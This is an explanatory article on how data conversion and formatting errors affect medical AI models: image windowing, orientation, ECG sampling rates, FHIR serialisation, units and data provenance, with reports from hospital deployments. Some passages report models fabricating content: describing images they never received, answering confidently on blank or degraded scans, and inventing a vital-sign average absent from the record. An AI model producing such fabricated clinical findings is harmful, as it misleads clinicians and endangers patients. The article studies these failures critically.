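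Some research files also need their raw values converted. CT-RATE, a research collection of chest CT scans, stores raw values, so *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) had to convert them with the slope and intercept from the dataset's metadata. Still, one documented procedure covers the whole collection, and a mistake in it would probably ruin the results of the first test run. A hospital fault can be harder to notice because it may affect only one scanner.

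Even when the rescaling is right, the window determines which differences remain visible, and developers choose very different windows. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google's open medical model MedGemma 1.5 puts several windows into the color channels of a single picture, with −1,024 to 1,024 in red and 0 to 80 in blue. For the CT-RATE scans, the zero-shot evaluation used one window for the lungs (−1,350 to 150) and another for the tissue between them (−160 to 240). *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography* (2026), a paper on bowel scans, includes a window from 0 to 500.

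The table shows how bright brain tissue and fresh blood (roughly 70 Hounsfield units) would appear in each of these windows, on a scale from 0% (black) to 100% (white).

| Window, in Hounsfield units | Brain tissue (40) | Fresh blood (70) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 80 | 50% | 88% | 38 |
| −160 to 240 | 50% | 58% | 8 |
| 0 to 500 | 8% | 14% | 6 |
| −1,350 to 150 | 93% | 95% | 2 |
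| −1,024 to 1,024 | 52% | 53% | 1 |

In an 8-bit image, the narrowest window separates a bleed from the surrounding brain by about 96 gray levels, and the widest by about four. A model that receives only the widest version has very little contrast for detecting the bleed, even though the file is valid.

Some software uses the window in the image's own header. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026) describes a model that detects fractures and writes reports on bone X-rays. Its conversion software uses the first window that the header lists and returns no image if either of the two necessary entries is missing, which staff can at least notice. It also applies the window to the stored values without rescaling them first. This may be harmless for bone X-rays, whose slope is often 1 and intercept 0, but the same code would produce the white head if someone reused it for CT.

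Average scores may not reveal a conversion error that affects only one manufacturer's files. Of the 1,404,105 X-rays in the developers' internal dataset, 96.93% came from Philips machines and 78 images came from Fujifilm machines. An error that affected only the Fujifilm files would barely change the average, but it could affect every patient at a hospital that used Fujifilm machines.

Saving what is on the screen avoids the conversion code but loses information. According to its documentation, the PNG export in *QICOM* (2026), a program for assessing image quality, uses the window on screen, which suits figures but not measurement. *Technical architecture for integrating vision-language models with DICOM viewers* (Albera, Colarieti and colleagues, 2026) points out that screenshots also discard the imaging plane and slice position. It proposes storing each view's settings so that software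 can render the view again. When a doctor pastes a screenshot into a chatbot, the image reflects whatever window was in use, and the chatbot gets no record of that window.

### Orientation, resampling and normalizing

An image's header describes how the rows and columns of its array are oriented relative to the patient. Software has to turn the image accordingly, because the array alone doesn't identify left and right. *Mammo-FM* (2025), which presents a model for mammograms, uses header entries for the side, the view and the patient's orientation to decide which images to flip. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes putting three collections of chest CT scans in the same axis order before training.

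A mistake in reading a scan's orientation can put a left-sided tumor on the right in the report. The brain is nearly symmetrical, so a mirrored scan looks normal. BraTS users rarely face this risk because the curators have already put every scan in the same orientation.

Resampling changes the number of pixels and the distance that each one represents. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2025) brings every CT scan to 240 slices by resampling it or adding empty slices, while the chest CT team mentioned above resampled its scans to half-millimeter cubes. Vision-language models then resize images again, each in its own way, so *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark for measuring structures in medical images, had to adjust the pixel size it gave to each model.

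Suppose a tumor is 30 pixels wide and each pixel represents 0.7 millimeters, so the tumor measures 21 millimeters. If the model's software shrinks the image to half its width and height, the tumor is 15 pixels wide. If the prompt still gives the pixel size as 0.7 millimeters, the calculated width will be 10.5 millimeters, half the true width.

The last step, normalizing, scales the brightness values to the range the model expects. The chest X-ray assistant's preprocessing mapped each image's lowest value to black and its highest to white. This works unless one pixel is far brighter than the rest. If tissue reaches 4,000 but a metal marker reaches 60,000, all the tissue ends up in about the darkest 17 of 256 gray levels.

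Normalizing is harder for MRI, whose values have no fixed physical meaning. The zero-shot evaluation scaled each MRI scan using only its non-zero values, ignoring the most extreme 0.5% at each end. BraTS scans have the skull removed and the background set to zero, so their non-zero values are all brain. In an ordinary hospital scan, the non-zero values would also include bright fat in the scalp and faint noise in the air around the head. The same brain could therefore come out lighter or darker than in the images the developers tested, even though the same code runs without an error.

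### An ECG read at the wrong speed

Signals depend on their headers in the same way. An electrocardiogram (ECG) file stores a list of voltages from the heart, and its header gives the sampling rate, the number of readings per second (Hz). At 80 beats a minute, a beat occurs every 0.75 seconds, so a 500 Hz recording has 375 readings from one beat to the next. If software uses 250 Hz instead, it treats those readings as 1.5 seconds and calculates a heart rate of 40 beats a minute.

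Every other duration doubles too. If the spike that marks the contraction of the main pumping chambers lasts a normal 90 milliseconds, the software would measure 180, which suggests a serious fault in the heart's electrical conduction. A model could then describe a slow heartbeat with delayed conduction and recommend urgent assessment for a pacemaker.

This error is harder to notice than the white CT scan because the stretched trace could easily pass for that of a patient who really has a heart rate of 40 and wide spikes. A research collection often has the same sampling rate throughout, so a developer can write that number into the code and never see it fail. One simple safeguard is to compare the recording's apparent length with what the machine normally produces, since a standard ten-second ECG would appear to last twenty seconds.

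### Why the report still reads well

An image encoder accepts any array of the right size, including a CT scan in which the whole head is white. The language component then generates probable text from the encoder's output and the prompt. Neither step requires a usable image. Nearly all the reports in the training data described usable images, so the model has had little training in reporting a problem with the file. If the prompt mentions a chest X-ray and a cough, the model can produce a plausible report from those words alone.

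MIRROR completely separates image analysis from report writing. Its report-writing component receives only text, such as a classifier's probabilities and the locations of suspicious areas. If a photographic negative misled the classifier, the report-writing component could not detect the error.

Models with direct access to the image can fail in much the same way. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that leading models readily described images they had not been given, in detail and with signs of disease. One model ranked first on a chest X-ray question-answering benchmark without any images. Scores fell markedly when the researchers explicitly told the models that they had no image and should guess. Prompt wording may therefore matter in hospitals, where reporting systems normally tell the model that an image is attached.

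In one example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the model InternVL3-38B gave the same answer to a question about a mass, "pituitary gland", whether it was shown the correct scan, an unrelated image or a blank one. A simple check of how much the pixel values varied caught the blank image, but it might miss a wrong image that isn't blank, such as a white head on a dark background.

Other models do use the image, and *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) counts MedGemma 1.5 among them. But a model can use an image without recognizing that it is faulty. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) tested 23 models and found them clearly worse than human experts at judging image quality, especially when the damage was mild.

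Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested whether a model stops answering as an image deteriorates. They took questions that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was entirely black. They looked for the point where the share of confident, correct answers fell to the score from always choosing the most common answer. At that point MedGemma could still choose "I don't know," but it gave a medical answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Some of these answers were still correct, so the figures measure how often the model answered, not how often it was wrong. The questions were multiple-choice, whereas a free-text report usually gives the model no explicit option to decline.

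### What controlled tests have measured

Experiments that change only how an image is presented come closest to isolating the effect of format. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on MRI slices from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, and half had a tumor that had spread there from elsewhere. The models had to name the tumor type or say they were unsure.

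The researchers then reversed the order of the slices without changing the images. This could easily happen in a hospital, where slices often arrive as separate files and software has to sort them. GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 5.6% of patients on scans with contrast dye and 14.4% on T2 scans, a type of MRI that highlights fluid. MedGemma-27B changed its answer for 23.9% and 48.9% of patients, respectively.

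MedGemma's figures partly reflect its low accuracy to begin with. On the T2 scans it was right for only 47.8% of patients and uncertain for 34.4%, and a model that is close to guessing will change its answers easily. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right for 80% of patients on the contrast scans, also changed 11.1% of its answers. Two of the models were also tested this way on 100 BraTS patients, with a different pair of tumor types. GPT-5.4 changed 8% of its answers on one scan type and 14% on the other, so BraTS's clean, aligned files did not prevent the problem.

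In another test, Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed the tumor or the swelling around it, much as if part of a series had failed to arrive. MedGemma still named a tumor type for 76.1% of patients on the contrast scans, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so for only 1.1% on the T2 scans. A neuroradiologist who reviewed 30 of the reduced sets answered "unsure" for all of them.

There is less evidence on windowing. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* that slight changes in exposure altered 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's, but the test used science questions with ordinary pictures. Their medical test set includes small changes of window, but they built it by searching for changes that altered a model's answer, so it cannot show how often a random change would do so.

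They also developed a correction that adjusts the model's internal activity as it generates an answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it restored 54.5% of the medical answers that a window change had altered. It also changed about 20% of the answers to untouched images, so it is hard to recommend as a substitute for setting the window correctly.

*XGLASS* (2026) presents a method for choosing the most relevant slices of a chest CT scan to give a vision-language model. The method was tested on two models with two renderings of the slices, one with a different window in each color channel and one with a single wide window. It helped both models under either rendering. This suggests that conclusions can hold when one sensible window is replaced with another, though both renderings used correctly rescaled values.

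The largest of these tests, *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 40 models on nearly 25,000 multiple-choice questions about images with 18 kinds of damage. Average accuracy on the damaged images was 36.6%, about three points lower than on the originals. For the nine commercial models, changes in intensity, the type of damage most like a windowing error, lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while imaging artifacts lowered it by 5.4. The models remained confident, meaning they tended to give the same answer when asked repeatedly.

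A three-point drop is modest, though Liu and colleagues call the loss of robustness severe. Their test was also deliberately mild. Radiologists set the levels of damage so that a diagnosis remained possible, and reviewers discarded images in which the relevant feature had disappeared. A skipped rescaling step could erase that feature, and the three-point figure doesn't include such cases.

*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes JPEG compression damage at five levels of severity, but its benchmark is a classification task, which is closer to predictive use than to report writing. None of these experiments converted the same studies with both a developer's and a hospital's method and compared the resulting reports.

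### What happened when PACS-AI went live

PACS-AI is an open-source platform that hospitals install on their own computers to run imaging models. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform runs at six Canadian hospitals, although one, Polytechnique Montréal, is an engineering school. Four of the sites mainly use it to analyze old data and have no usage figures. All the job counts come from the Montreal Heart Institute.

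The platform checks the hospital's image archive, usually every 60 seconds. It identifies suitable studies by their DICOM headers, copies them to a local server and sends them to the models selected by the site's rules. Each model runs in a container, a package that includes the software it needs. Three models were live in Montreal, all for coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. They were predictive models that estimated how well the heart's chambers pumped or how narrow its arteries were.

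Between June 6 and July 22, 2026, 413 studies produced 607 jobs, where a job is one model applied to one study. The platform completed 515 jobs and failed on 92, or 15.2%. In all 92 failures, the study contained no series that matched the model's target modality, diagnostic coronary angiography, so the platform rejected the job before the model ran.

Failing this way is fairly safe because a clinician gets a stated reason instead of a wrong number. Kadoury and colleagues do not report how many of the 92 rejections were mistakes. The platform was right to refuse if the patient had come for another procedure and nobody had recorded a diagnostic angiogram, but if the angiogram existed under an unexpected label, better header handling would have let the job run. With three models running, the 92 failed jobs could come from as few as 31 studies.

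A job can also finish when the model has received the wrong input. Montreal clinicians gave 140 negative ratings to model outputs, 19 of them because the series or laterality was wrong, so some mistakes got past the automatic checks.

Kadoury and colleagues also observed that the same model, even when given the right images, performed differently with different PyTorch libraries, the software developers use to prepare images and run neural networks. Some libraries processed the images differently from others. The researchers don't say how large the differences were or which step caused them, but resizing is an obvious candidate, because libraries use different formulas to calculate the new pixels. The team now sends test examinations with each container so that a hospital can check that it gets the expected results.

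They also audited the registry, the platform's catalog of models. Several models lacked the files that contain their trained parameters. The echocardiography packages could not be built cleanly because parts were missing, including the component that identifies each view and routes it to the right model. One model's information sheet listed the wrong type of scan. The registry listed more models than actually worked, but the audit caught these faults before any affected model reached clinicians.

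The registry also includes a clinical generative model, MedGemma 1.5, which drafts reports on chest X-rays. It had reached only the lowest of four readiness levels, which means the team had shown it could run on the platform. The team says this does not make it ready for clinical use. PACS-AI is good evidence that routing and software differences cause problems in a live hospital, but it provides no error rate for generated reports.

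### Getting the output back into the hospital

Clinicians can't use a result that exists only as an array on a research server. Bridge, Gorman and colleagues explain in *Highdicom* (2021) that research models generally return results in custom formats that hospital image systems can't read and that lack the information needed to interpret the results. They built highdicom, a free Python library, to convert such results into objects in DICOM, the standard format for medical images.

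The Highdicom library covers two main kinds of output. A DICOM Segmentation marks a region, such as a tumor, pixel by pixel. A structured report stores findings as pairs of names and values, such as a diameter and its length in millimeters, with codes from standard medical vocabularies. Highdicom copies the patient and study details from the original images, adds references to those images and checks that the new object meets the DICOM standard's requirements. These checks concern the object's form, so an outline on the wrong side of the brain could still pass them if the conversion software had mirrored the scan.

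Bridge and colleagues demonstrated the library mainly with predictive models that detect lung tumors. Generated prose is a less natural fit. A developer can store a whole paragraph as one text entry in a structured report, but other software would then have as much trouble extracting a measurement from it as from a PDF. PACS-AI supports structured reports, segmentations and radiotherapy planning outlines, and its MedGemma demonstration lets the reader save the drafted text into the patient's study.

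Models that generate images also produce output that lacks a valid DICOM header. *medigan* (Osuala, Skorupko and colleagues, 2022) collects 21 pretrained models that produce synthetic mammograms, X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy images. Many such models start from random noise, so there is no patient, scanner or examination date to record. The missing header hardly matters if researchers use the images only to train other models. But if someone invents header details so that the file opens in a hospital viewer, the archive will contain what looks like a real person's scan.

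An image computed from a real patient's scan has a true source, but copying the source's whole header can also cause errors. For example, when a model turns an MRI scan into a CT-like image, the patient's identity and position in the scanner carry over, but the image type and the meaning of the pixel values do not. The developer has to mark the image as derived and supply the slope and intercept that convert its pixel values to Hounsfield units. If the MRI header is left unchanged, the next program will treat the image as an MRI scan and may not apply the CT rescaling.

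## Why does a hospital's record system give the model a different patient history?

Like DICOM files, a patient's written record must be converted before a model can use it. Everyone who uses MIMIC-IV starts from the same files, but a hospital has to assemble the record afresh for every request, while staff are still adding to it. The model receives only the resulting text. Two requests about the same patient on the same day can therefore start from different histories, and either can differ from what a doctor would find in the chart.

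According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the facts needed for one discharge summary may be scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and separate laboratory and radiology results. Roughly 80% of the data in an electronic health record is free text.

### How ChatEHR assembles a record

When a clinician at Stanford asks ChatEHR a question, the software fetches the selected parts of the record. Most of the data come in FHIR format. Shah and colleagues process the rest, including referral records and information about organ transplants, in its original form. The software then counts the tokens to pick a suitable language model.

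Most answers arrive in under 20 seconds. Larger records take up to 50 seconds, and assembling the record accounts for two-thirds of that. For complex patients, assembly takes over 95% of the response time, so a faster language model would barely shorten the wait. A hospital that wants faster answers is more likely to fetch less data or keep a stored copy of the record, which may be out of date by the time someone uses it.

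More than half of ChatEHR sessions also drew on records from other organizations, which arrive through health information exchanges, the networks that hospitals and clinics use to share records. One pilot user described a lymph node biopsy that the hospital couldn't classify after almost 70 special stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from outside Stanford that led to a definitive diagnosis. Once these outside records were available, users immediately expected scanned documents too. A scan is a picture of a page, so unless software extracts the text, a language model may receive little more than the document's title.

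### What each step can lose

The choice of dates can make a summary misleading even when every entry is correct. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, used in three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University, that drafts the documents nurses use to hand patients over at the end of a shift. The system takes data from nine hospital systems, including those of the laboratory, operating room and blood bank, and sends Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a separate prompt for most sections of the document.

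Each type of data has its own time limit, such as 8 hours for blood glucose, 24 hours for radiology reports and 48 hours for other laboratory results. The prompt includes an instruction to write "No radiology reports available" if there are no radiology findings from the past 24 hours. The model would write this for a patient who had a CT scan 30 hours ago. Nurses who know about the 24-hour limit will understand it, but a doctor covering from another ward could easily conclude that nobody had scanned the patient.

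Some systems let the language model choose which parts of the record to read. *LLMonFHIR* evaluates an app that lets patients ask questions about their own records. Physicians gave its answers a median of 5 out of 5 for accuracy and saw no hallucinations. But the model requested different parts of the record when a question was repeated, and it sometimes left out relevant data.

Merging sources creates other problems. If a hospital lists a blood thinner as warfarin and an outside clinic lists it as Coumadin, its brand name, the merged record may appear to show two drugs. Dates can also conflict, because a FHIR test result can include both the time of the sample and the time the laboratory released the result. Suppose a doctor takes a blood sample on Monday and starts antibiotics on Tuesday, and the laboratory reports bacteria on Thursday. If the software sorts by release time, the infection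 appears two days after the doctor started treating it.

This could explain some of the errors in the order of events that Stanford's reviewers found during the ChatEHR pilot, but models also get dates wrong on research data. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated summaries of records from the research dataset MIMIC-IV, with no live hospital data feed involved. They gave the lowest score for correctness 17 times, 14 of them for summaries that at first seemed to give the wrong postoperative day. Some of these may not have been real errors, since a surgeon who counts the day of the operation as day 1 will disagree with a summary that counts it as day 0.

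Serialisation can reverse the meaning of an entry. In FHIR, a diagnosis has a separate field that shows whether doctors have confirmed it or ruled it out. If the serialisation code copies the diagnosis name but skips that field, "pulmonary embolism, refuted" becomes "pulmonary embolism," and the model will describe a blood clot in the lung that the patient never had.

Corrected results carry a similar risk. A laboratory might report a dangerously high potassium of 6.8, discover that the sample was damaged and replace the result with a normal 4.2. FHIR has a status for corrected results, but a copy of the record saved before the correction will still contain the 6.8.

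The last step is to make the text fit the model's input limit. Cutting the oldest entries may remove the only mention of a drug allergy. Splitting the record keeps every entry, but a penicillin allergy may end up in one piece and a penicillin order in another, so neither piece shows the conflict.

A model can answer poorly when a patient's record is longer than the model supports. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested several models on records of up to 26,739 tokens. Llama-Poro-2-70B answered 92.6% of questions correctly for the shortest quarter of the records, but only 6.2% for the longest quarter, where records exceeded the length it supported. The patients and questions differed between the quarters, but this can hardly explain the drop, because Llama-3.1-70B, a model of the same size, fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%.

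### A normal glucose that reads as an emergency

Some countries report blood glucose in millimoles per liter (mmol/L) and others in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). The conversion is simple:

glucose in mg/dL = glucose in mmol/L × 18

A glucose of 5.5 mmol/L is about 99 mg/dL, which is normal. FHIR stores the number and the unit in separate fields, so if the serialisation code copies only the number, the prompt contains "Glucose 5.5." A model that interprets this as mg/dL will treat it as dangerously low (about 0.3 mmol/L) and may write that the patient needs sugar immediately.

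A doctor would probably catch that mistake, because a patient with so little glucose would normally be unconscious. Misreading a high value could do more harm. A patient at 20 mmol/L (360 mg/dL) may need insulin, but if the unit is missing and the model assumes mg/dL, it would treat 20 as severely low and could recommend sugar instead.

In the Taiwanese system, the model is prompted for the date, time and value of each glucose reading, but not the unit. This is harmless as long as every laboratory uses the same unit. For other laboratory tests, the model is also prompted for the reference range, which usually identifies the unit. A normal range of about 4 to 6 for glucose, for example, can only be in mmol/L. The glucose prompt doesn't include the range, so it would need changing before a hospital used it on records that mix units.

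### Results that missed the overnight draft

Missing information was the most common problem in the pilot of Stanford's MedAgentBrief, which drafts the hospital course section of discharge summaries. François Grolleau and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. For ten weeks in 2025, the tool wrote drafts overnight from doctors' notes and emailed them to the 11 physicians on a general medicine unit, who could use, edit or ignore them.

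Physicians used the generated text for 57% of the 384 discharges and gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), an epocrates synopsis for doctors, attributes many of the omissions to events that happened after the tool had written the draft, laboratory and pathology data stored outside the notes, and the model's failure to identify some details as important.

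A better model would help only with the last of these. To fix the others, the hospital would have to run the tool again before discharge and give it the laboratory and pathology results directly. The synopsis doesn't break down the 25 omissions by cause, so it's impossible to say how many came from the data path.

Stanford University (2026) reported that the study showed the summaries to be safe. Physicians rated 88 of the 100 summaries as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. However, only 12 of the 100 came from the 165 drafts that physicians hadn't used. If physicians ignored the worst drafts without commenting on them, the true rates of error and harm would be higher than the study found.

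An earlier paper, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, found that with every model tested, the tool's multi-step process captured more of the important facts than a single prompt did, although it cost more. But revision cannot add a pathology result missing from the notes.

### An average temperature that nobody recorded

During development and testing, the Taiwanese developers asked Gemini to extract patients' vital signs and arrange them in order. It sometimes added an average body temperature that was not in the source record.

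In these cases the data path had worked, since the nursing system had supplied the readings. The developers rewrote the prompts to forbid values that weren't in the record and required nurses to check every draft, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and had ordinary software display the recorded values, which it can do without making any up. The model still summarizes radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

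In routine use, the average time to complete a handover document fell from 3.45–4.32 minutes per patient, depending on the hospital and shift, to 1.17–2.54 minutes. The earlier figures cover only one month. Nurses edited 51–86% of the drafts, but Chen, Wu and colleagues did not classify the edits, so many may have been additions or changes of wording. At one hospital, the counts of edited drafts for October and November are identical on all three shifts, which suggests a copying mistake in the published data.

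### The same record in different formats

In 2024, Hager and colleagues tested then-current language models on 2,400 MIMIC cases of abdominal disease and found them sensitive to the order and amount of information. Newer models are much more capable, and later experiments have examined format separately.

*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) compared raw FHIR data with three simpler formats. Five open models had to read the records of 200 synthetic patients and list each patient's current medications. One model produced no usable answers with any format. The table shows the other four models' F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of current drugs that a model found with the share of drugs on its list that were correct.

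| Model | Raw FHIR | Table | Sentences | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63.6 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 64.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.5 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8 | 92.5 | 94.7 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 87.4 |

Mistral-7B gained 19 points when it received sentences instead of raw FHIR. But the code that produced the sentences had already done much of the model's task by listing current drugs first under their own heading. The model still gained 15 points from a table without that heading, which suggests that most of the improvement came from removing the nested structure. Input length may also account for some of the gain, because the raw data of 13 patients exceeded the length that Mistral-7B was built for. Even if the model had failed completely on all 13, this would explain at most 6.5 of the 19 points.

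Pator recommends raw FHIR for the largest model, but raw FHIR scored only about one point higher than sentences, and the difference was not statistically significant. The same model's poor result on the timeline is probably mostly a scoring problem. The model often added a drug's code number to its name, and the scoring required an exact match. Adding a code to every name for a patient would produce a score of zero, and the model scored zero for 25 of the 200 patients, which is enough to explain the whole drop.

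The models generally omitted drugs more often than they invented them, as in the MedAgentBrief pilot. Mistral-7B found 96% of current drugs when patients took one, but 24% when they took 11. The number of years in the record made no difference. Synthetic records are tidier than real ones, so these models would probably do worse in a hospital.

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models the same real vital signs from MIMIC-IV as structured data, as sentences in one fixed pattern, and in the varied wording of real clinical notes. GPT-5 always found a single requested value in the structured data, and found it 98.75% of the time in the note-style text. When it had to count the readings that met a condition, its accuracy fell from 78.6% with structured data to 62.2% with note-style text. It scored 79.6% with the fixed sentences,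 so prose in itself didn't cause the drop.

The note-style text was at least twice as long as the other versions, and a manual check found faults in 4% of a sample. Those faults could add up when a question covers dozens of readings. But Nguyen and colleagues also changed only the abbreviations and units in the fixed sentences, which avoids both problems. Abbreviating measurement names and leaving out units each led to more errors, and doing both was worse. Changing the punctuation or the order of the measurements hardly mattered. Programmers can make serialisation code print full names and units, but they can't control how clinicians type their notes.

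The format of patient data doesn't always affect a model's performance. *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* tested this by converting structured patient data into plain sentences, and the models' performance did not change. But those records were simple lists of answers from a form, which are much easier to read than nested FHIR data.

### How much of the record to include

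The size of a FHIR record can be a bigger obstacle than its layout. Pator notes that one patient's complete record can exceed 800,000 lines. *FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) compared two ways of answering questions about records from MIMIC-IV. In the first, OpenAI's o4-mini read the relevant FHIR data, using about 630,000 tokens per question. In the second, it wrote a short query that separate software ran on the record, using about 1,600 tokens. The second method reduced the failure rate on questions in clinicians' wording from 36% to 9%.

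However, a query can run properly and still return the wrong answer, and no model exceeded 42% accuracy without further training. Training on examples raised one OpenAI model's share of correct queries from 27% to 79%. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), which used 2,931 clinical questions, also found that models had trouble both retrieving the right FHIR data and reasoning about it.

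More text isn't necessarily harmful if the model can process it. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, the quality of very short patient summaries stayed about the same regardless of the number of notes. Reviewers gave higher ratings when the input included imaging reports and echocardiograms than when these existed but the system had not selected them. Patients whose echocardiograms the system selected may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that adding the reports improved the summaries. But it suggests that which notes a tool reads matters more than the share it reads (5.8% for Epic's inpatient tool).

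### Why FHIR does not settle what an entry means

FHIR specifies where software should put a test result, its date and its code, but it does not make every hospital use the same codes. Frew and colleagues argue that a model trained to write their queries would work with any record system that meets the US standard for shared health data. Yet one of their example queries, written to check whether a patient's last blood test found any organisms, searches for a code list that belongs to MIMIC. At a hospital with different codes, the same query could run without an error and find nothing, and a model might then report that the test was negative.

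Somebody therefore has to match each hospital's codes and fields to a shared set. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* (Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa, 2026) identifies the time and expertise this takes as a barrier to adopting standards such as FHIR. The Taiwanese developers expect that if they move their handover system to a hospital with a different record system, they would have to map the data, connect the laboratory and radiology systems, set access rights and adapt the prompts to local templates and documentation policies.

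Even when codes match perfectly, some clinical terms are open to interpretation. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that checks an AI agent's planned actions, such as sending a referral, before they take effect. The paper demonstrates it on MIMIC-IV data in FHIR format but not in live care. Some of the software's rules are the same at every hospital. For example, every claim must point to its source, and the software may not approve an action while an uncertainty is unresolved.

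Each hospital sets other rules for itself within fixed limits. For example, "hemodynamic instability" means that a patient's circulation is failing, but hospitals may define it differently. One might require an average arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, while another might choose a different pressure or duration. A patient with identical FHIR readings at both hospitals could then be classified as unstable at only one of them. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting such thresholds in shadow mode, a form of silent trial, before a hospital relies on them.

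ClinGuard also checks that required fields are present and contain the right type of data. A glucose of 5.5 with the wrong unit would pass that check, because the field contains a number and the unit is filled in. To catch such errors, a hospital could print the prompts for a few real patients and have a clinician compare them with the charts, especially the units, ruled-out diagnoses and corrected results.

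## What goes wrong when data and outputs cannot be traced to their source?

If a doctor finds a mistake in a summary three weeks after the model generated it, the same request may produce a different prompt, because the laboratory has since corrected a result or a physician has signed a report. The vendor may also have replaced the model. To investigate the mistake, the hospital needs a record of the prompt and model version that the software saved when it generated the summary.

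That record, the provenance, has to cover the model's training data, the input assembled for each patient, and the output. For the output, it should include the model version, the prompt and any changes people made afterwards. Chen and colleagues call current frameworks for managing medical data "largely aspirational rather than operational." The best-documented failures involve the training data of predictive models.

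### Training data nobody can vouch for

Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a dataset, hosts two large datasets that purportedly describe patients with stroke and diabetes. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues traced the use of these datasets in the medical literature and found no reliable account of where either came from. The datasets scored 0 out of 9 on the provenance items in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where two of the researchers work.

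The tables contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real hospital data. Even so, the researchers found 124 published papers that used the tables to build models. The papers that named a source for the stroke data contradicted one another. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) lists clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization and the consulting firm McKinsey among the claimed origins.

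All these models were predictive. Three were likely used in clinical practice and another 11 were built into computer or phone tools, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. A clinic using one of them cannot find out whether "stroke" in the table meant a diagnosis confirmed by a scan or a patient's own report, or whether the patients existed. Testing the model on rows held back from the same table wouldn't help, because if a program generated the rows, the test rows will follow the same invented pattern as the training rows and the model will score well.

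The papers then made the data look more respectable. When critics challenged one paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026 because the authors could not establish where the data came from. Eighty-six review articles had cited at least some of the flagged papers, and readers of a review are even less likely to notice the problem. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* covers ten studies that used Kaggle data and three that used electronic health records, but its passage on datasets does not identify the Kaggle datasets.

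Another Kaggle collection supposedly shows people who have had a stroke, but it includes photographs of Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney. Many of its other images show Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by a stroke. Researchers used the collection to train a model to detect strokes in real time. Such a model could learn to mistake Bell's palsy for a stroke, and a hospital that didn't know the images' history would have trouble explaining the false alarms.

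No equivalent case seems to be on record for a clinical generative model. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of these tools are built on general-purpose language models whose developers disclose little about the training text. If such a model keeps suggesting an outdated drug dose, a hospital cannot check whether the dose came from an old textbook, a patient forum or text generated by another model.

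### What the model received, and what people changed

Suppose a handover document states that no radiology reports are available, but the patient had a CT scan the day before. The scan may have fallen outside the software's time limit, as it could in the Taiwanese system. The connection to the radiology system may have failed, or the model may have received the report but failed to use it. The chart looks the same in all three cases. A saved list of the entries the software fetched would at least show whether the report reached the model. Staff should check the model and prompt if it did, and the time limit and connection if it didn't.

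Running the request again is a poor substitute for tracing an output to its source. When Epic's inpatient tool regenerated a summary, for example, the meaning usually changed. An error that disappears on the second attempt may have come from data that have since changed or from the model's normal variation between runs.

The model's output needs its own record because people edit it. Suppose a signed discharge summary lists a drug at 250 mg instead of 25 mg. The model may have added the extra zero, copied it from an earlier note, or drafted the correct dose before a resident mistyped it. If the EHR keeps only the signed text, nobody can tell which happened, and the hospital might spend months adjusting a prompt that didn't cause the error.

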